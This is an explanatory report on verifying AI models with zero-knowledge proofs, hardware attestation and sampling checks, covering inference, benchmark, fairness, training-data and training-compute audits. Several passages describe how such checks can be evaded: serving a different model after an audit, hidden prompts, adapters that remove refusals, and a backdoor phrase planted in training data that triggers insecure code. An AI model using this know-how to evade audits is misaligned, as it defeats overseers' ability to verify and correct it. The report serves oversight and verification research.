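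Flock is a prototype that its creators wrote with the help of AI coding agents and don't recommend for production. It is fast partly because it proves many runs of one fixed circuit rather than arbitrary programs. It can prove hash chains and Merkle tree paths, but proving complete signature checks is so far possible only in principle.

Drake's announcement gave a higher number, about a million hashes per second on a laptop, with 100 times the computation of ordinary hashing. According to Ivezic, this drew on an automated project that uses AI to optimise proof code and had published no paper or method. Rothblum helped to build the system that made Poseidon unnecessary for Ethereum, and he also helps to oversee the tests of Poseidon as a member of the Poseidon initiative's advisory board. His dual role doesn't affect the benchmarks, which others can repeat with the open-source code.

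Drake had left the choice of standard hash open. On 24 November, the Ethereum Foundation's researchers recommended Keccak-256 (Danga, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*). They compared it with Poseidon, BLAKE2, BLAKE3 and SHA-256, and said they wanted "the largest public body of cryptanalysis" and a wide security margin. They rejected BLAKE3, the fastest to prove, because it has only seven rounds and few researchers have studied it. By then BLAKE3 had reached about 2.2 million calls per second on a machine with 16 virtual processors, while Keccak had reached more than 500,000 on the researchers' target hardware.

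This trade-off is different for a model's weights. A signature check hashes many short inputs, so its speed depends on the number of calls per second. A file of weights fills every call, and Keccak takes in more than twice as much data per call as BLAKE3. In Flock's single-core results, Keccak is therefore only about 20% slower than BLAKE3 on long inputs, and it is faster than SHA-256.

### The case for keeping Poseidon

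Ethereum's decision affects a design that doesn't exist yet. Its developers aim for a production-quality proof system in 2027 and the first deployments in 2028, but independent teams still have to agree to all of this. The blockchains Solana, Starknet and Stellar already have built-in support for Poseidon, and many other systems depend on it. In a call for research grants, the Ethereum Foundation itself ranked Poseidon among the top performers in recent STARK benchmarks.

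The strongest technical reason to keep circuit-friendly hashes is that most proofs contain more than hashes. Neural networks consist mainly of multiplications of whole numbers. A circuit over a prime field can do each multiplication in a single constraint, but a circuit of bits needs many AND gates for it. Halo2 circuits for neural networks therefore work over prime fields, and a developer who recomputes a hash in the same circuit needs one that is efficient there. In Plonky2, another prime-field system, SHA-256 used 9.42 gigabytes of memory and Poseidon about a thousandth of that, according to the benchmark notes, and faster binary-field systems don't change those figures.

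Poseidon can also help in *recursion*, where one proof shows that another proof is valid. The forum post's author runs a blockchain in which each block's proof verifies the proof of the block before it, so verification time matters. In a benchmark of hashes in Binius, Keccak did better than the binary-field version of Poseidon2 by most measures. Its proving time was 0.425 seconds against 0.564, and its proof was 438 kibibytes against 507. But verification took 46.59 milliseconds with Keccak and 6.52 with Poseidon2. Another participant objected that the Keccak circuit may be badly written. The author accepted that the benchmark can't settle this and asked for a better circuit.

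These arguments apply when a proof has to contain the hash. A developer who commits to a whole model can usually keep the hash outside the proof, as FlashProve does with its BLAKE2 hashes. The systems that can handle the largest models therefore have the least need for a circuit-friendly hash.

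## Which claims about a trained system can be proved, and what does a valid proof leave open?

A developer can prove a claim about a committed model only if the claim can be stated as a calculation, such as "this model answers 71% of these questions correctly." That excludes claims like "this model is safe." Proofs about a single response take the least computation. Proving a test score involves one response per question, and a fairness measurement usually takes more questions than a plain score. Proofs about training take far more computation, because training a model takes far more computation than testing it.

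### A single response

FlashProve takes 9 to 59 seconds on one GPU to show that a committed model produced a particular response. Such proofs could protect customers from being served a cheaper substitute and could support claims made to third parties. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) quotes two examples from Anthropic's researchers: a developer might claim that an advanced cybersecurity model has checked a software library for vulnerabilities, or a company might claim that a suitable model has approved its business plan.

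A proof could confirm that the model approved the plan, but not how many times the company had asked. If the company tried a hundred prompts and the model approved the plan once, the proof of that one reply would still be valid. An investor should therefore read the prompt and give little weight to a single favourable answer.

AI labs would first have to publish a commitment to each model they release. According to Сизов, neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve.

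### A score on a fixed test

The table assumes a test of 10,000 multiple-choice prompts, each 1,024 tokens long with one answer token to check, and uses the rates that Pogorelec reports.

| | Per prompt | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Proving on one H100 | 9.3 s | 26 hours |
| Size of the proofs | 18.78 MB | 190 GB |
| Verifying one after another | 17 s | 47 hours |

Running the same prompts without proofs would take about 22 minutes of GPU time, given the 72-fold overhead. The developer also needs 39 minutes to make the commitment if it has not already done so.

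Verification takes longer than proving here, but the auditor can shorten it by checking proofs in parallel. One processor thread verifies a proof in 21 seconds, so 24 threads, each checking a different proof, could finish in about two and a half hours if they don't slow each other down.

The auditor could also ask for fewer proofs. The developer would publish all 10,000 answers, and the auditor would pick 366 at random for the developer to prove, as in the spot checks that Kang and colleagues proposed. The 366 proofs take about an hour to make and fill 7 gigabytes, but falsified answers could still have raised the score by about one percentage point.

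A score on 10,000 questions only estimates how the model would do on similar ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error is about 1.2 points if the auditor drew the questions at random.

With the 2024 system from South and colleagues, proving 10,000 single-token answers from nanoGPT would have taken about 320 days on one machine. Maverick, the model in the FlashProve tests, has 1.6 million times as many weights as nanoGPT. For short questions with short answers, the computation needed for a proof is no longer a serious obstacle.

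### Long agent runs and sampled replies

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A run of 200,000 tokens doesn't fit into FlashProve's window of 1,024, and cutting it into 200 pieces would change the calculation, because the agent's last line can depend on everything since the first instruction. A proof about only the last 1,024 tokens would show what the model writes without the rest of the run, which could be quite different from what it wrote with it. Attestable's window of 16,000 tokens, the limit that noze reports, would cover only 8% of the run.

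The work also grows faster than the length of the run, because an ordinary attention layer compares each token with all the earlier ones. A run of 200,000 tokens is about 195 times as long as FlashProve's window but involves about 38,000 times as many comparisons.

FlashProve accepts only the highest-scoring token, which is a problem for services that draw tokens at random. In principle, a provider could fix its random numbers in advance and prove that they led to its reply, but FlashProve's published tests don't cover this. A provider that chose the numbers freely could try twenty sets and keep the one with the best benchmark score.

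Even with fixed random numbers, rounding would occasionally make the integer model and the floating-point model choose different tokens. If this happened to one token in a thousand, an honestly generated reply of 1,000 tokens would match completely only 37% of the time.

### Fairness

A fairness criterion compares how a model treats different groups. One common criterion, *demographic parity*, requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants in every group. Once the developer has proved each decision, comparing the groups takes very little extra work.

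The computing time depends mainly on the number of people in the test. A margin of one percentage point requires about 15,000 people in each group. If a group makes up 5% of a random sample, the sample must include about 300,000 people, and proving one decision for each would take about 780 H100-hours at FlashProve's rate. If the auditor compares two groups and draws 15,000 people from each, the proofs would take only about 78 H100-hours.

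Lenders can use much smaller models than Maverick. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) tests its audit on decision trees, neural networks and XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. With 100 trees, each applying at most three tests to an applicant, and 10,000 samples with 10 features each, the proof took 42 seconds to make and 2 seconds to verify.

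AudiFair was designed to avoid two faults in earlier schemes. Some let a dishonest provider pass with a model that did not meet the standard, and others required continuous audits with real users after deployment. One danger is that the provider controls the test data. A lender that approves 60% of men and 40% of women could supply a test set in which the women have unusually high incomes. The approval rates on that set might then be equal, and a proof of those rates would be correct even though the lender's usual rates differ.

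AudiFair uses *coin tossing* to prevent this kind of manipulation. In a simple version, the developer commits to a random number, the auditor replies with another, and the developer then opens its commitment. Both sides add the numbers and use the result to generate the test data. For example, if the developer chose 60 and the auditor chose 50, the result is 7 modulo 103. Neither could steer the result, because each had to fix its number without knowing the other's. The developer also has to commit to its model before the toss.

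Coin tossing makes the choice of data fair, but the data still have to resemble real applicants. If the generator drew income and age independently, for instance, the test would contain too many teenagers with high incomes. AudiFair certifies a model entirely before deployment, so its certificate can't show which model the lender uses afterwards.

### Training data

The most direct way to show which data a model learned from is to prove every training step, as in ZkAudit. Kaizen, a system from 2024, merges the proof of each new step with the proof of all the earlier ones, so the final proof stays the same size regardless of the number of steps. Generating the proof still took about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

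In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) do not prove every step, because they consider this generally unscalable for large language models. Instead, an authority such as a hospital signs information about an approved dataset, the developer commits to the model's parameters, and a proof links the model's response to the approved dataset. They report that the proofs take less than a second.

The method is faster but supports a weaker claim. The paper describes the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the dataset. The model may still have learned from other data. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model usually starts from a model that another company trained on web text, and the hospital's signature doesn't cover that text.

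Even a complete proof of training doesn't show whose data the developer used. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. The company could prove that it trained its model correctly on a committed dataset even if that dataset consisted entirely of the bank's records. If the bank gave its records to an auditor for comparison, it might violate European data-protection law.

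In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its records before training starts. The trainer's proof shows which training examples are among those records, without revealing any of them to the auditor. Checking one example takes 4.5 milliseconds, and proving a training step takes up to about 3 seconds. These times are for linear and logistic regression with at most 23 features, so they are a poor guide to how long a neural network would take.

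The protocol also doesn't yet enforce that the trainer's two commitments contain the same data. The trainer commits to the data by column for the training proof and by row for the comparison with the bank's records, so a dishonest trainer could train on stolen records and submit harmless ones for comparison. Sharma calls fixing this the highest priority for future work. An exact comparison would also miss a stolen record if the trainer had changed a single digit.

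### Training compute

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and regulators rely on developers to report their own totals. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to check these reports:

1. **Commit to a plan.** Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset, the initial weights and a limit on the number of operations.
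2. **Record the run.** During training, the developer's hardware hashes intermediate results into Merkle trees. A device that belongs to the auditor separately hashes the traffic between machines.
3. **Answer challenges.** The auditor picks a step and some random entries from its results. The developer repeats the step and proves that these entries follow from the committed data and weights.
4. **Keep count.** Each proof adds the step's operations to a running total and checks that the total is still below the limit.

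The scheme includes the auditor's device because the developer produces all the other records and could otherwise invent consistent records of training that never took place. The scheme therefore needs physical access to the data centre as well as cryptography.

The Merkle trees use Poseidon, which suits this task because the circuit only recomputes short paths for the entries that the auditor picks and never hashes the whole model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put a 30-level Poseidon path at about 1,500 constraints and a 20-level SHA-256 path at about 150,000.

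The scheme would add an estimated 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of this would pay for making the calculations exactly repeatable, since GPUs normally add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. In an earlier estimate, training took about 500,000 times as much work, but the 2 to 10% excludes the work of making the proofs.

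A proof about one whole training step needs about 2.6 × 10^13 constraints, even though it checks only a sample of the entries. At an assumed rate of one million constraints per second per GPU, this takes about 7,200 GPU-hours. Training the model takes about 10 million GPU-hours, so 14 such proofs would add 1% to that. A frontier training run has millions of steps, so an auditor would have to rely mainly on narrower challenges. A challenge about one matrix in one layer would take roughly 2 to 8 GPU-hours.

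Sampling can also miss small changes. An auditor who checks 4,605 random entries of a matrix will almost certainly detect changes to 1% of the matrix's entries, but has only a 37% chance of detecting changes to 0.01% of them.

The title's claim that such verification "is possible" is stronger than the evidence. Nobody has built the system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say its target values are "not yet measured". The estimate for repeatable calculations comes from a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. They also report that the backward pass of attention, one part of each training step, becomes 23 to 82% slower when it has to be repeatable, and that the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Training on long texts could therefore have a higher overhead than they estimate.

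The paper lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is to prove that backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to the model's errors, was done correctly in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Kaizen proved it for 10 million weights, but in the exact arithmetic of a finite field. With floating-point numbers, the goal is a transformer with only a million weights, and failure could force a redesign of the whole protocol. Hardware faults are also a problem, because a run of this size might contain 100 to 1,000 silent errors, and any one of them looks just like a deliberate change.

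They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it leaves out much of how developers now build frontier models.

Even a finished system would count only the operations in the declared run. A developer could end that run at 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold, and continue training the same weights in another data centre. The proofs about the declared run would remain valid. A regulator could detect the extra training by also requiring proof that the model in use has the final weights from the declared run.

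### From the audited model to the one in use

A proof of a benchmark result remains valid even if the developer then serves a smaller model. Customers can detect the swap only through proofs about the answers they themselves receive. Regulators could also require such proofs to enforce a list of approved models, an application Razzaq mentions.

Proofs that took less computation would do a lot to close this gap. At the current overhead, customers have to rely on random checks, and a sample of 366 answers has only a 31% chance of revealing a swap that affects 0.1% of all answers. If proving an answer took little more computation than producing it, the provider could supply a proof every time. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

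Proofs protect only people who ask for them, no matter how easy they become to produce. If a developer uses an unreleased model inside its own company, there is no customer to request a proof.

Quantization may also make the model in the proof behave differently from the one in use. Anthropic tested FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Maverick, but the normal service in its speed comparison ran an 8-bit version. The two versions would have different commitments. They probably agree on most questions, but safety tests often involve close calls. If a dangerous request is narrowly refused by the 4-bit version but narrowly answered by the 8-bit version, an audit of the 4-bit version will record a refusal even though customers using the 8-bit version will get an answer.

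A developer could avoid this by serving the integer model itself. If proofs took less computation, the developer could instead prove the floating-point calculation directly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one floating-point multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, whereas R1CS needs one for the same step in a finite field. The proof would also have to specify the type of GPU, because different GPUs round and add numbers slightly differently.

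### Prompts, adapters and tools

The weights are only one part of a product, and a developer can change the others without touching the commitment.

A bank might pass an audit with a neutral prompt and later add a hidden instruction to recommend its own loans first. Every answer would still come from the committed model. To rule this out, the proof has to cover the whole input and show that the hidden part matches a prompt the auditor approved.

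An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the main weights stay the same. A developer could truthfully say that its main weights match the audited commitment while an adapter removes the model's refusals. The auditor therefore has to check that the commitment and the proof cover every weight used in the calculation.

Tools give a model outside information. If a model recommends a medicine after reading a web page, a proof can show that the model produced the recommendation from the page's text. With a system such as TLSNotary, the provider could also prove which website sent the page. Neither proof shows that the advice on the page is right.

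Proofs that needed fewer computing resources would make it practical to cover longer prompts, adapters and the programs that connect a model to its tools, but the information from those tools would be no more reliable.

### Bad tests and unsafe models

A proof that takes less computation doesn't improve a badly chosen test. Suppose a lender proves that it approves half the applicants in each of two groups. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second would repay a loan, even a lender that could predict repayment perfectly would have to reject three in eight of the applicants who would repay in the first group and none in the second. It would meet demographic parity but fail a standard that requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. People have to decide which standard matters, because the proof can only confirm the approval rates.

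Safety tests also require someone to judge the answers. If another model does the grading, a developer can prove that the grader gave an answer full marks, but the grader may still have missed a security flaw in the code it was grading.

Tests can also miss rare behaviour. A developer, or somebody who tampered with the training data, might have taught a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. If the phrase occurs in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 random prompts will miss it 99% of the time. A test of a million prompts would take about 2,600 H100-hours to prove at FlashProve's current rate and would still miss it 37% of the time. Proofs that took less compute would make larger tests practical, but a rarer phrase could still escape them.

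## When would an auditor need a zero-knowledge proof instead of a cheaper check?

An auditor needs a zero-knowledge proof when the developer won't show the weights to anyone the auditor trusts and they can't agree on hardware that both trust. In most other cases, a cheaper check is enough.

An inspector who is allowed to see the weights can hash them with SHA-256. With *hardware attestation*, a chip signs a record of the software it is running. For models with public weights, CommitLLM, a protocol from 2026, lets a customer check samples of the calculation. Also in 2026, the company Ritual proposed hiding test tokens in encrypted prompts.

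| Method | Whom the auditor must trust | Who sees the weights | Main cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 and an inspector | The inspector | Developer and inspector | Minutes of hashing, plus the inspection | Standard tools |
| Hardware attestation | Chip maker, data-centre operator, builder of the attested software | Developer | Special hardware and key management | In production, but not for the largest models |
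| CommitLLM | Nobody, but most of the calculation goes unchecked | Everybody | 12–14% while generating, plus the commitments | Prototype |
| Ritual's protocol | Two servers that don't collude, and whoever prepares the test values | Everybody | 22 seconds per token for a 7-billion-weight model | Research code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the system needs no trusted setup | Developer | 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time | Prototype |

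### A hash and an inspector

Hashing a model takes little time outside a proof. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Anthropic used to test FlashProve takes up about 232 gigabytes, so a processor that hashes one gigabyte per second needs about four minutes. An auditor with access to the weights can compare the result with the published hash and then run any test on them, including tests the developer never sees.

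To check that customers are still getting the inspected model, the inspector has to return and hash the files on the serving machines, or rerun a sample of logged requests. Reruns don't always match, because GPU results vary slightly from run to run. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Roy Rinberg has built a prototype to deal with this variation.

Ordinary logs are weaker evidence. Logging is off by default on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to noze. Once a customer turns it on, the log shows that a request took place but not which weights served it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident ledger that links each model to its tests, approvals and deployments. This would expose anyone who later rewrote an entry, but not a developer who entered the wrong model in the first place.

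### Hardware attestation

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the operating system can't read. The design works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them.
2. When the machine starts, a security chip hashes each stage of the start-up, including the program that will load the model.
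3. The hardware signs these hashes with a private key.
4. A key server compares the signed hashes with a list of approved values. If they match, it releases the key to the weights.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and runs the model.

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) gives a working example with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. The proof that the hardware is genuine relies on keys the manufacturers burn into the chips. The customer's computer also checks the hash of the software against a published value.

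Anthropic and Pattern Labs designed their system to keep weights and user data secret, not to support audits. The program that loads the model is generic, so the same program, with the same hash, can run many different models. An attestation of that program therefore doesn't show which weights it loaded, and an auditor needs a system that also measures the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists loading the expected model among the things that attestation can show. The chip computes the hash in the ordinary way, so SHA-256 is adequate.

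The auditor also has to trust whoever built the program, because a developer who compiled it alone could add a hidden function that swaps the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend publishing the source code and making the build *reproducible*, so that anyone can compile the code and get an identical file. The key server also has to stop accepting old versions with known flaws, because an attacker could run one to get at the weights.

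Physical attacks are the harder problem. Anthropic says in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* that it will rely on its computing providers for the security of the building and of the software that separates virtual machines. According to noze, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100's protection. This may be acceptable when a customer wants privacy from a reputable cloud company. It is much less acceptable in an audit, because a developer who owns the data centre can have months of unsupervised access to the chips the audit relies on.

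Attestation is nevertheless further along than the cryptographic methods. Google described a production attestation system in November 2025. Anthropic called its design "just a sketch", and according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current systems are typically not practical for frontier models with several terabytes of weights. Such models need many connected accelerators, and the report by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the security of those connections.

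### Checking samples of an open-weight model

The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems (2026) in Argentina and the company LambdaClass announced CommitLLM in April. A customer might use it to check that a hosting company is running Llama 70B as promised. The host serves the model on GPUs as usual and returns each reply with a short receipt that commits the host to the intermediate results. The customer can later challenge some tokens. The host then reveals the data for those tokens, and the customer checks them on a CPU.

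The check on matrix products uses *Freivalds' algorithm*. Suppose one row of a matrix holds the weights 5 and 2, another holds 4 and 1, and the inputs are 3 and 1. The correct outputs are 17 and 13. Before using the service, the customer draws two secret numbers, say 10 and 2, and uses them to combine the rows:

10 · (5, 2) + 2 · (4, 1) = (58, 22).

To check the outputs, the customer compares 58 · 3 + 22 · 1 with 10 · 17 + 2 · 13. Both equal 196. If the host had reported 17 and 14, the second sum would be 198. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, as in Llama 70B, the check replaces 67 million multiplications with about 16,000.

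A host that knew the secret numbers could cheat by reporting 18 and 8, because 10 · 18 + 2 · 8 is also 196. The customer therefore has to combine the rows privately, which requires the weights, and this limits CommitLLM to open-weight models. A developer with secret weights can't combine the rows for the auditor, because it would have to know the auditor's secret numbers.

The attention step needs a looser check because GPUs don't reproduce it exactly. The customer recomputes it and accepts small differences. LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* reports that, in tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, more than 99.8% of the values were within one step on an 8-bit scale, and the worst were 8 or 9 steps off. A host could make changes that stay within the customer's tolerance.

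Recording the data slows generation by 12 to 14%, according to the announcement. That figure excludes the larger overhead of making the commitments, which LambdaClass measures separately. The host also has to store the data until the challenge period ends.

For Llama 70B, which has 80 layers, checking one token takes about 1.3 milliseconds in a routine audit of 10 layers and about 10 milliseconds in a full audit. If the host swapped in a different model, every layer would be wrong and a single challenge would reveal it. Tampering with only one layer would be harder to detect, because 10 randomly chosen layers include that one only an eighth of the time. The customer would need to challenge about 20 tokens for a 93% chance of catching it. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that in such schemes, a committed record can contain invalid calculations outside the part the verifier checks.

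Other schemes provide weaker evidence but require less computation. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider commits to features that a second, smaller network extracts from the model's internal activity. The guarantee is statistical, and the scheme adds 18.5% to the running time for a single request but at most 2.1% for 32 requests together.

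*IMMACULATE* (2026) extends the commit-and-audit idea to secret weights. The provider publishes a hash of its model. For each reply, it also commits to the scores used to choose each token, which takes about a kilobyte of storage per token. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity after receiving the reply and demands a proof. Because the provider commits to its scores before it learns who is asking, it can't behave well only for auditors.

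### Test tokens in an encrypted prompt

Ritual's method starts from a service that already uses *secure multi-party computation* to hide prompts from the companies running the model. The customer splits the prompt into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers, which run the model together without either being able to read the prompt.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* uses this secrecy to check the model. The customer inserts three test tokens at random positions and sets the model's attention so that the test tokens and the real prompt don't affect each other. The customer then compares the scores returned for the test tokens with those a trusted party computed in advance using the correct model. In a prompt of 128 tokens, the servers have about one chance in 366,000 of guessing where all three test tokens are.

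In tests on models with up to 8 billion weights, the scores distinguished a model from altered copies of it. On the paper's measure, honest runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9. Converting a model to 8-bit numbers changed the scores by at least 3,499, and a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471.

A dishonest server can still skip part of the work, because if it leaves out one of the 131 tokens at random, there is a 98% chance that the token isn't one of the three test tokens. A second version of the protocol therefore adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the whole prompt, and a small network predicts the pattern from the model's output. A server that skips a token can guess the pattern correctly at most 1% of the time. However, the network is right only about 99% of the time. If its errors are independent across positions, an honest server would fail the check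 on 72% of prompts with 128 tokens.

The paper reports that this version is about 15 times faster than zkLLM. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, it took 22 seconds per generated token, compared with 370 for zkLLM. FlashProve has since made that comparison out of date, although it ran on a newer GPU. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) also reports a two-server protocol for private inference that is about 11 to 14 times faster than the one Ritual tested.

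"Cheap" in the title refers to the overhead the check adds when the customer has already accepted the overhead of privacy. The protocol also assumes public weights, servers that don't collude, and an honest party to prepare the test values. It is better suited to a customer sending confidential prompts to an open-weight model than to an auditor checking a model with secret weights.

### What current law requires

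Current AI laws don't appear to require a developer to fix the audited weights with a hash or any other commitment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The transparency report doesn't have to contain a hash of the weights. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes similar duties, with 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

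Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A general duty to undergo an audit doesn't require anyone to record which weights the auditor examined. For New York and Illinois, though, this conclusion is based on summaries that may omit details of the laws.

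The EU AI Act comes closest. It requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to state the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions. A version number isn't cryptographically binding, because the developer can change the file and keep the number. The Act also relies on trusted inspectors. Some outside assessors can get access to a trained model's parameters if other ways of checking it prove insufficient, and they must keep what they learn confidential.

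### Proofs for compliance

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, by contrast, calls the conflict between the transparency regulators want and the secrecy companies need "intractable", and proposes zero-knowledge proofs as the solution. Its framework, ZKMLOps, builds these proofs into the process a company uses to develop and maintain its models.

The paper's example is a bank that has to show an auditing firm that its credit scores come from the approved model. After the firm sends its request, the bank's engineers write a short document stating the audit's purpose, the stage of the model's life it covers, and the proof system they chose. The software then runs the setup, sends the verification key to the auditor, generates the proof and verifies it. The result is "compliant" or "non compliant".

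This verdict confirms that the approved model computed the score, but not that the model should have been approved.

Such a document can also easily misdescribe its proof system. The paper selects ezkl and describes it as quantum-secure, with a transparent setup. But ezkl normally uses KZG commitments, which have neither property. An auditor who relied on the bank's document wouldn't think to ask who generated the setup parameters.

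The tests cover only proofs of single predictions by small networks. For LeNet5, a classic classifier of handwritten digits, ezkl took 66 seconds to make a proof, while a specialised system based on the sumcheck protocol took a third of a second. ZKMLOps lets users swap one proof system for another without changing the rest of the software, which is useful when proving times differ by a factor of 200. It is a framework for organising proofs, and no regulator has to accept its results.

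### Rivals with no common inspector

The case for zero-knowledge proofs is strongest when the parties can't agree on an inspector. Suppose two rival states agree to deploy only models that have passed certain tests. Each would regard the other's inspectors as spies, and might suspect that a neutral inspector could be bribed or hacked. Attestation would require each side to trust chips and keys that the other side might control. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestation from hardware in an adversary's data centre is probably not enough on its own when the adversary is a state.

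A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. Each state can check the proofs with a verifier it wrote itself, and neither has to reveal its weights. Other countries can check the same proofs.

Developers may want such agreements as well. OpenAI has suggested that it might be useful to coordinate a slowdown at "critical junctures", and leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would prefer a collective slowdown to racing. No company wants to slow down alone, so each would need evidence that the others were slowing down too. Anthropic says proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

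A state could prove everything that happens on its declared machines and still run a forbidden model on others, so verifying a treaty would also require physical evidence. Researchers at the AViD workshop discussed sensors that measure a data centre's power use, and challenges that show what its memory is used for.

The argument for a zero-knowledge proof is weaker between rival companies in one country, because they can usually agree on an auditing firm, bind it with a contract and sue it if it leaks the weights.

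### Auditors who need the weights anyway

FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, as Pogorelec reports, which is a much stronger objection to proving every request than to spot checks. Proving one request in 1,000 would add only about 7 to 10% to a provider's GPU time, less than CommitLLM's recording adds to every request.

The more serious objection is that a thorough auditor often needs the weights themselves. The auditor may want to examine the model's internal activity to look for a hidden trigger, or fine-tune the model to find out what it could do without its safety training. The developer could in principle prove the result of each experiment, but the auditor would have to specify each one in advance and wait for its proof before choosing the next. An auditor with direct access can follow up on whatever looks odd, and a SHA-256 hash is enough to record which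 model was audited.

Zero-knowledge audits also work poorly for secret tests, because the developer makes the proof and so has to see the questions. This rules out tests built from classified information about weapons, for example, and any test is less useful once the developer has seen it. A trusted execution environment can hold both the weights and the questions without revealing either side's secret to the other, so attestation is the better choice for secret tests despite its weaknesses.

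Proofs can still help after an inspection, because customers and foreign regulators may not trust the inspector's word about which model is running today. They can't check FlashProve's proofs against a SHA-256 hash, so the inspector has to recompute FlashProve's own commitment before losing access to the weights.
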